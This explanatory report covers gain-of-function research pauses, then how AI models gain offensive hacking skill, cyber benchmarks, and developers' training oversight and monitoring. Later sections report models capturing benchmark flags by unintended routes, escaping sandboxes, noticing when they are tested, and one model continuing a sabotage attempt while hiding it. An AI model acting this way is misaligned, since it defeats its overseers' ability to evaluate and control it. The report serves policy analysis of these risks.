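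In July 2025 NIH suspended about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. That figure, which news reports still repeated in 2026, comes from an NIH list, not a published NIH breakdown. *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post* reported on the suspensions. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, then counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among more than 40, a higher number than in the first press reports. The group opposed the suspensions, but counting grants by disease leaves little room for bias. *Science* also obtained a letter about the review in which Memoli told the White House that NIH might suspend another 172 awards.

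Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. NIH had classified twelve of them under the part of the definition that covers resistance to useful drugs. Treatment Action Group replied that the scientists were studying resistance that already exists and some of the projects were designed to weaken the bacterium. It also cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies after NIH's reviewers judged them safe.

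Read literally, the definition covers an experiment that makes tuberculosis resistant to a drug. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so specialists do not usually consider it a likely cause of a sudden, dangerous outbreak. The same suspension also stopped some projects that used only antibodies against deadly viruses, not pathogens, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article.

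The list included almost no virus research. Ebright told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition, and that the NIH staff responsible for virology had failed to report them. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who advised NIH on the new policy until August 2025, was also disappointed. He said officials drafting the policy argued about how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

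If Ebright is right, NIH stopped research that posed little danger and left alone the research that had prompted the order. The public evidence is better for the first claim, because the suspended grants are known. To test the second, someone independent would have to read the virology grants that NIH left off the list.

Memoli described the pause as temporary. Stopping every project on the list might have been a sensible precaution if the final decisions had come within a few weeks, but in summer 2026 NIH said that all 40 projects would remain suspended. It had also suspended at least several more.

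### What the critics of oversight want

The argument about whether oversight is too weak or too strict began long before the suspension. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist now at Stanford University, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that some of these experiments are too risky even under strict safety rules. In 2018, the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall argued with a colleague that the experiments can reveal how viruses evolve and help develop vaccines, provided that safety and security are strict. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) presents both views.

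Both sides accept that accidents are possible but disagree about how far laboratories can reduce the risk and whether a safer experiment would teach scientists the same thing. Lipsitch and another colleague suggested using less dangerous viruses as stand-ins. Virologists object that a stand-in may not infect cells, survive in the environment or provoke an immune response in the same way. When HHS reviewed the two bird flu projects, its reviewers decided that no equally good alternative existed. Because the reviewers were anonymous, critics could not judge how hard they had looked for one.

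Ebright argues that a funding agency that wants research to succeed should not be responsible for sending it to outside reviewers. Better safety equipment or a clearer definition would not answer that objection as long as the agency controlled referral.

People who run biosafety programmes have more practical complaints. In October 2024 Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop on the 2024 policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants supported the policy's aims, but found it badly written and did not know how to apply it. One called its language "very nebulous". They expected two institutions to read the same rule differently, and they wanted examples as well as definitions. The workshop suggests that even willing institutions would have struggled to comply, but it does not measure how institutions in general would have behaved, because the participants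 came by invitation and the policy never took effect.

### Reactions to the 2026 policy

Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, presented the July 2026 policy as an answer to the complaint about conflicts of interest, writing in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he also called the policy the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

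ASPR says that a federally funded research and development centre, an outside organisation that does long-term research for the government, will run the new review panel. This should give the panel some independence from NIH, although the government will still fund it.

Many scientists were less enthusiastic. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, told *Science*, as quoted by SEJ, that agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was "intended to put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. More specifically, Gronvall objected that scientists often cannot predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it. A scientist who must declare dangerous results in advance and risks losing funding for up to five years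 might choose a different subject.

Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy could help bring other countries up to US safety standards. In the US, he would rather spend money on facilities and training than ban research that might help detect or treat disease.

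Hospital infection specialists had mixed views. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, called for strict safeguards but said ending this research would weaken defence against pandemics. Vangie Dennis, a nursing consultant, saw the policy as a way to reduce risk while supporting science. Brenna Doran, another consultant, asked what gap the new panel would fill and who would choose its members.

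P3CO's record provides part of the answer to Doran's question, because the department's reviewers had no way to find cases that nobody referred. The new panel can find such cases through audits, but how well it uses that power will depend on its members and budget, neither of which is public yet.

### Is there evidence that the pauses helped?

Supporters can argue that a pause prevents accidents by stopping the experiments that could cause them. This argument applies to the two bird flu projects, whose scientists could not use NIH money for the disputed work for more than four years, but not to the 10 projects that NIH exempted or to the coronavirus work in Wuhan. The US funding pause also did not bind privately funded laboratories.

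There is no good evidence that a pause reduced the number of accidents. None of the literature and policy reports GAO reviewed identified an incident, illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed could not name one either. The eighth believed that such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". If there were no accidents before a pause, the absence of accidents during it is not evidence that the pause worked. And if the main danger is a very rare catastrophe, three years without one would be likely with or without a pause.

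The Congressional Research Service notes that US institutions report laboratory incidents under different rules, that some incidents are recorded only in the institution's own files, and that no single database collects them all. No one can therefore compare the rate of minor accidents before, during and after the 2014 pause. Better records of small accidents and near misses might help show what the pause achieved.

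Researchers might also have moved their work abroad. Workshop participants feared that rules for federally funded research would push it towards places with less oversight, including other countries. The fear is plausible because oversight is still "overwhelmingly national and fragmented", as Patnaik (2026) puts it in *Beyond Fauci*. But no study seems to have tracked laboratories or funding across borders during any of the pauses. The Wuhan project was designed from the start as a study in China, so it is not an example of work moving abroad, and it continued because NIH decided that the pause did not apply.

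There is more evidence that the rules changed what scientists did. Under the 2014 pause, scientists spent grant money on other research. In 2019 NIH had a research network remove the enhanced-pathogen work from its proposal, and NIAID's procedures allowed applicants to make similar changes before anyone outside saw the plan. It is unknown whether scientists also began to describe the same experiments in safer-sounding terms. Godbold and colleagues studied how papers use the phrase "gain of function" but did not compare papers from before and after a pause.

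The pauses' drawbacks are almost as uncertain as their benefits. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, ASM (2025) warned NIH that the latest suspensions would make it harder to develop treatments and diagnostic tests. That seems likely for at least some of the tuberculosis studies, but nobody has estimated how long a drug or vaccine will be delayed. Experts do not agree on whether the riskier research leads to medicines. Four of the eight experts GAO interviewed said it had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses, and the other four disagreed.

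### Lessons for other fields

An expert panel is of little use if the people who want a project to go ahead can keep it from the panel, and P3CO had no public check on this. An independent body could read a random sample of the unreferred projects each year and publish how many should have gone to the panel. Such an audit would have tested Ebright's accusation directly and might have cleared NIH.

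Agencies should publish totals for their risk reviews even when the details are secret. The programme that regulates select agents already reports how many restricted experiments it reviewed, approved and refused each year. Officials at ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that they would support publishing similar totals for risk reviews. These would show whether reviewers ever refuse anything, and would not reveal how to make a virus.

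**An order to pause work should state what happens to each project if the deadline passes.** The researchers who called the 2012 halt planned for 60 days, but it lasted about a year. The policy that the 2025 order called for came more than ten months late. An order could, for example, let low-risk projects resume automatically while the most dangerous ones stay suspended.

Officials could have tested the 2025 definition by asking several groups of specialists which of a few dozen existing grants it covered. If the groups had disagreed about tuberculosis or antibody research, officials could have fixed the wording before anyone lost funding. Gillum and colleagues' participants made a similar request when they called for practical examples.

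To know whether a pause works, a government needs records of accidents, near misses, relocated projects and delayed results from before the pause began. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risks of high-containment laboratories, including private ones. By December 2025 the government had still not given any agency that job.

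## How do AI models learn to attack computers?

An AI model can learn to break into computers without its developer intending it, because ordinary training in programming teaches many of the same skills. By contrast, a virologist who wants to make a virus more transmissible has to design an experiment to do it. Developers can also train a model on hacking exercises or adjust a finished model for security work. If the weights are public, outsiders can continue the training. A model's skills may come from several of these routes, and the public rarely learns how much each one contributed.

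### Hacking as a by-product of general training

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers on its own during tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these abilities were the main reason the company offered the model only to selected partners. Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train these abilities, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

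Training in general skills such as coding and planning could plausibly make a model better at attacking computers. Finding a security flaw means reading code closely and noticing a case the programmer did not expect, which is also how programmers find ordinary bugs. Exploiting the flaw takes planning and many rounds of trying something, reading the error message and trying again. Autonomy, the ability to keep working towards a goal without help, matters because an attack on a network can take dozens of steps, and a model that loses track after five will fail even if it knows a great deal about security.

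Anthropic's claim, however, is narrower than the one in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, which states that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. A developer could avoid training a model to hack and still include plenty of security material in its training data. Anthropic describes the training data as a private mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It mentions filtering the data but doesn't specify whether the filters removed security material, and the web is full of published exploits and descriptions of old flaws.

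There is some indirect evidence that the choice of training affects how well a model can attack computers. Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, was much stronger than its predecessor at programming. But in *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews developers' reports on new models, judged that it lagged in cyber offence, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. Anthropic later reported that another model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it published.

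Size may explain part of that gap, since Opus 5 was cheaper and Mowshowitz thought the Mythos models benefited from being large. To separate the effect of size from that of the security material, a developer would have to train two models of the same size and leave the material out of one. If Mowshowitz is right, though, developers can limit hacking skill somewhat while improving programming skill.

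### Reinforcement learning on hacking exercises

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the designers hide a secret string of characters, the flag, somewhere the model should not be able to reach. If the model submits the right string, it must have broken in, so no expert has to review what it did. Wei points out in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that many cybersecurity tasks have this kind of success signal built in.

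During training, the model tries to break into the same practice target many times, with some randomness in its choices so that the attempts differ. A program looks for the flag or tests whether the exploit works, then scores each success 1 and each failure 0. In one common method, the software compares each score with the average for that exercise before it adjusts the weights. If the model succeeds in 2 of 16 attempts, the average is 0.125, so each success counts as +0.875 and each failure as −0.125, and the update pushes the model strongly towards what worked. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the exercise. Developers therefore need exercises that the model can sometimes solve, or a checker that gives credit for partial progress.

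A checker can also reward the wrong thing. ExploitGym, a test that university researchers built from 898 flaws in widely used software, gives the model one known flaw at a time and a hidden flag to capture by exploiting it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 through the intended flaw and 69 in some other way. ExploitGym's designers added a second AI model to judge which flaw each attempt used. Without that judge, training on such exercises would reinforce any method of capturing the flag, including ones the designers didn't want to teach.

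ExploitGym is a test, and these results do not show that anyone trained Mythos Preview on it. But a test and a training exercise need almost the same parts: a target, a way to interact with it and an automatic check. Anthropic, where Cheng and colleagues work, has published the software and data for another of its hacking tests. Anyone who wanted to train a model on a published test of this kind would find much of the work already done.

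### Tuning a finished model for security work

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. It can add skills, change which requests a model accepts, or both. OpenAI did both with GPT-5.4-Cyber. The new skill OpenAI described was reverse engineering compiled software, which means working out what a program does without seeing the code its authors wrote. Analysts do this to check suspicious programs for malware, and it can also reveal flaws in commercial software.

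OpenAI's announcement included no test scores and did not describe the training examples, so it is unclear how much skill the fine-tuning added and how much it gave users access to skill that the general model, GPT-5.4, already had. To find out, OpenAI could remove the refusals from both models and give them the same exercises. Developers already make models suited to this comparison. Anthropic, for example, keeps a "helpful only" version of its models without safeguards during training and uses it in some risk tests.

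OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced its next security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, two weeks after GPT-5.5, the general model it was fine-tuned from. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits. Because the two have different underlying models, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the fine-tuning either.

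Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. A rule about models specially trained for security could therefore cover GPT-5.4-Cyber but not Mythos.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more cautious. While preparing to release Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. Specialised training may not keep a model ahead for long. In April OpenAI predicted that future models would "rapidly exceed even the best purpose-built models of today". If so, general training will mostly determine what a model can do, and fine-tuning will mainly affect how easily people can use it.

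### Retraining by outsiders

Zhuo and colleagues warned that outsiders who have a model's weights can remove its refusals. Outsiders can also make an AI agent better at hacking, and Boyi Wei and other researchers at Princeton University studied how few resources that takes.

They allowed eight hours on an H100, a chip that data centres use for AI, which cost less than $36. On a set of capture-the-flag exercises called InterCode-CTF, Wei reports, this budget raised the agent's success rate by more than 40% compared with where it started. If that is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, an agent that solved 50 exercises out of 100 would now solve at least 70. The researchers tried five methods:

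- running the agent on the same exercise several times
- letting it take more steps before it had to stop
- rewriting its instructions in light of earlier failures
- fine-tuning the underlying model on the agent's own successful attempts
- changing how the agent plans its work and uses its tools.

Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It is a simple method related to reinforcement learning, in which the researchers train the model only on successful attempts. But rewriting the instructions showed the most potential, so the study is stronger evidence that hacking agents are cheap to improve than that retraining is the best way to improve them.

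The price also leaves out the largest cost, training the original model, which an outsider doesn't have to pay. Gains on practice exercises also don't show that the agent could break into a defended network. Running an agent repeatedly works best if failed attempts leave no trace, but a company's security staff might notice the first attempt and block the second. The researchers found that the gains varied a lot between exercises that reset after each action and those in which earlier actions had lasting effects.

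On the other hand, some criminals could afford to spend far more than $36. Wei notes that ransomware, which locks up victims' files until they pay, brings in more than $1 billion a year. Closed models are not fully protected either, because some developers let customers fine-tune a model over the internet without downloading it. Wei recommends that safety testers measure how a model's success rate rises with the money an attacker spends, because a single score at release may soon be too low.

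Attackers can now do serious damage with downloadable models on a modest budget. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser before they reach users, and the model worked backwards from these fixes to write exploits for six recent Firefox releases. An attack took about $1,000 of computing. If someone with an unpatched browser opened the attacker's web page, the attacker could read files on the computer and steal passwords stored in the browser.

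Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already argued in June that nobody could restrict such capabilities to well-meaning users. The Firefox experiment supports this claim for flaws that have a published fix. It does not show that open-weight models can find unknown flaws as well as the best closed models, because GLM 5.3 could use the fix to work out where to look.

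### What could Mythos Preview do?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete these exercises before April 2025, and two years before the evaluation, the best models barely managed beginner ones.

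Such exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network. An attacker must complete 32 steps in the right order to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. The table compares its results on this network and on three tests that Cheng and colleagues describe.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Best available comparison |
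|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Take over a simulated company network in 32 steps | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 steps on average |
| ExploitBench | Write exploits for 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code | Full control of V8 for 21 flaws | No other model managed any with the same tools |
| ExploitGym | Write exploits for 898 old flaws in many programs | 157, using the intended flaw | Claude Opus 4.6: 15 |
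| SCONE-bench | Steal simulated money from 12 smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency | $35 million, with all 12 exploited | About $20 million |

ExploitBench is especially informative because it separates reaching a flaw from using it. Every model could trigger the flaws, but most got little further. A program checks for 16 abilities that an attacker gains on the way to full control. It repeats some checks with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a model cannot pass by memorising an address. The transcripts are also scanned for other kinds of cheating. Anthropic ran its own models, and ExploitBench's developers then checked the results.

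Mythos Preview wrote at least one exploit that it did not simply copy from the web. This exploit worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones for the same flaw worked only sometimes. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build ExploitBench, knew of no public information about the technique it used. Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had discussed the technique privately but dismissed it as too complex.

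These targets are still easier to attack than a well-run organisation. ExploitGym's main results come from tests with standard protections switched off. AISI gave the model access to the network before it started, and nobody defended the simulated company or responded to alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say how it would do against better defences.

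The tests may also underestimate the model. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and success was still rising at that limit. Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulation, of industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the office network. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version solved both simulations. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend as well.

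### Is it better at finding flaws, or only at exploiting them?

An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and a model may improve much faster at one task than at the other. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the public evidence on both. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The margin of error for Mythos Preview was wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even the low end would be a real jump.

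Epoch AI offers two explanations for why some people found the two models equally good. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Several older tests had also become too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In May 2026, after Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its partners, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

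The maintainers of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data that many experts and AI scanners had already checked, received reports of one real, low-severity flaw and four false alarms. By contrast, *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes getting 372 reports about radare2, an open-source program for analysing software, and finding no false alarms. The maintainer had already fixed everything an earlier OpenAI programme had found, and concluded that Mythos "really did find way more".

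The radare2 result is impressive, but besides running a model, Anthropic's scanner built the program, ran it and verified each finding. The maintainer thought this supporting software deserved much of the credit. Similarly, Riegler and colleagues found that a small model lost most of its ability without the software around it. A fair comparison would give an old model and a new one the same tools, code and budget. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in this area is that it raises fewer false alarms and rates the seriousness of flaws more accurately, which saves people time.

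People still have to decide what to use these models on and what to do with the results. Early users told Axios that human direction and checking remained important. The need for human work limits how much a company can do with a model, but an attacker may need only one working exploit.

### Newer models

Mythos Preview's scores were soon out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer measure further progress. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score on ExploitGym as 42.4%, compared with about 17% for Mythos Preview. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws allow a full exploit. If OpenAI used the same set-up, Astra succeeded with roughly two thirds of the exploitable flaws. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber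 Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI classed the model as critical after weeks of testing.

Anthropic's models improved more gradually. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs on the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, and Mythos 5, which came out in June, succeeded in 36.7%, according to figures Epoch AI collected. Anthropic found that the 5.1 models matched or beat Mythos 5 across its cyber tests.

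The newest version, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic reports that it is better at finding flaws and less likely to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). METR (2026), an independent evaluator, considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was testing the model's ability to do AI research, not to hack, but writing exploits also has checkable answers, so the same improvements in training could plausibly have helped with both.

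### What developers do not disclose

Developers publish far more about what their models can do than about how the models learned to do it. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists Mythos 5's training data, training methods, size and design as undisclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, saw no meaningful difference between the training summary for the November models and earlier summaries. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's abilities to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could describe almost any recent model.

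Outsiders therefore do not know how many hacking exercises, if any, these companies used in reinforcement learning, whether the practice targets were copies of real software, or what the checkers rewarded. If a small part of a model's programming exercises dealt with security flaws, one developer could honestly call its hacking skill a by-product, while another might call the same mix of exercises targeted cyber training.

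Some of this secrecy is understandable, because publishing a full collection of exercises would help competitors and might help someone train a model for crime. But disclosing the share of exercises that involved hacking would reveal very little. Anthropic should be able to calculate that share, since its report on Mythos Preview describes monitoring the model's behaviour during training and analysing records of its reinforcement learning. An auditor with access to such records could check whether a company had trained a model to hack, while the exercises stayed private.

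## Who reviews this training now?

In the United States and Europe, the company that trains a model is also the main reviewer of the training. Its staff choose the tests and decide which results are dangerous and whether to continue. Government institutes and independent evaluators also test some models, mostly by agreement with the company, and new laws make the largest developers publish their safety rules. But none of these laws requires a developer to get outside permission before starting a training run.

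### What counts as dangerous hacking ability?

AI companies began publishing policies on severe risks in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All the policies in METR's original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises further safeguards.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), cyber thresholds usually concern a model's ability either to give people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks or to carry out a whole attack on its own. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step up. The Forum is an association of large AI developers, so the "emerging consensus" it describes is among the companies that have to follow the rules.

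| Company | Cyber threshold | Who decides | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | **High:** automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. **Critical:** writes working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
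| Anthropic | None in its voluntary policy of July 2026; a separate compliance framework covers cyber offence | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No set response to hacking ability in the voluntary policy |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale (as of January 2026) | A governance body inside the company | That body must accept the case for safety before general release |

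Companies could reach different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model can find new flaws in a well-protected browser and write exploits for them, but only with guidance from a moderately skilled person. That might cross Amazon's threshold, which covers help given to such a person, but not OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires the model to work without human help. Meta also sets a cyber threshold for widespread fraud, and Microsoft grades models on four levels from low to critical.

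Words such as "significant" and "material" have no agreed meaning in these policies, so each company uses its own judgement. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that most thresholds concern attackers with little skill, and few mention state-backed hackers, who could do the most harm.

No single test can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the Forum thinks it is still unclear which combination of evidence would. Developers often run three tests, all of which need an existing model: one before they add safeguards, to see the most the model can do; one after they add them; and one shortly before release.

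### Who decides at Anthropic?

In January 2026 the Forum still listed a cyber threshold for Anthropic. The company rewrote its main safety policy the following month. The version in force from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, even though Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its cyber capability.

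To comply with a California law, Anthropic wrote a separate framework that covers cyber offence and sorts models by level of capability. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 under both documents before releasing it to vetted users.

The February rewrite also weakened Anthropic's earlier promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

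Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approve the report and any training or release plans that follow from it. If a major part of the argument for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the directors, must also approve.

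An outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that the public could not judge its conclusions. "Highly capable" refers to the ability to automate AI research, so a model that excels at hacking might not qualify. Since April, the trust can request an outside review at any time and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026).

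Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated research, because of what it expected from future models. Outside review may therefore become more common, but not because of hacking ability.

### Checks before and during a training run

Anthropic examined the training exercises for Mythos Preview before using them. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company looked for exercises that a model could pass by cheating and for instructions that did not match the reward, and it found and fixed many problems. In a separate check for exercises that might teach a model to seek power, none scored highly.

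During reinforcement learning, Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview's attempts at exercises for bad behaviour that earlier checks had missed. Those checks had let some faulty exercises through, and the company admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors made the model a significant danger, but considered the same standard of work inadequate for more capable models.

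These checks were meant to catch exercises that teach a model to misbehave, not ones that teach it to hack, so a well-designed hacking exercise with no loopholes would pass.

Anthropic then introduced a 24-hour review before employees could use the model widely as an agent. The review covered alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) note in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were already using the model under monitoring. Anthropic was most concerned about long tasks with network access, which were hard to test in a day.

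More time would have helped, but perhaps not enough. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, reviewers may approve it based on behaviour that does not last. Verma and Tkeshelashvili would therefore rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. These measures should catch problems that a short test cannot, but only after people have started using the model.

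### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of safety leaders inside the company, recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, revealed a weakness in this arrangement. OpenAI had been stricter with its customers' use of models than with some of its own. It believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

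The company then had to decide what to do about Astra, a separate model:

- **July.** After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.
- **7 August.** In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It halted internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules.
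- **18 August.** The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).
- **28 August.** The large run restarted under new security rules.
- **1 September.** OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

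OpenAI had more evidence for the rating than a benchmark score. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra found and used two unknown flaws while taking that test. Experts also directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working exploits. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI appears to have given Astra the higher rating before publishing evidence that it met the full definition.

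OpenAI's decision that Astra was safe enough to release is harder to judge. In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's announcement does not give a minimum refusal rate for release. The people who made the decision also had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

OpenAI now uses automated monitors to watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

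In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments like those the aviation and nuclear industries use.

According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, one OpenAI employee writes the safety case and another writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. OpenAI was still introducing these guidelines at the end of September.

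This is close to the prior review that biologists face. But every reviewer works for OpenAI, and the main concern is again a model that doesn't follow its developers' instructions. A model that follows instructions and is very good at hacking can still be dangerous, depending on who gives the instructions.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This monitoring covers tests like the one that led to the break-in.

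### Testing by outsiders

AISI, the UK institute, tests models by agreement with their developers. It measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability and tested whether the model would sabotage work. The model did not sabotage an ordinary research task when AISI started it on one. But when AISI placed it in the middle of a sabotage attempt, it continued the sabotage twice as often as earlier models and usually tried to hide what it was doing, Verma and Tkeshelashvili report. These findings can inform decisions about release and internal use, but they come too late to inform the decision to train the model.

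The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test important models before and after release. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to let government agencies and some AI safety organisations test Astra. This let them look for problems but gave them no say in whether OpenAI released it.

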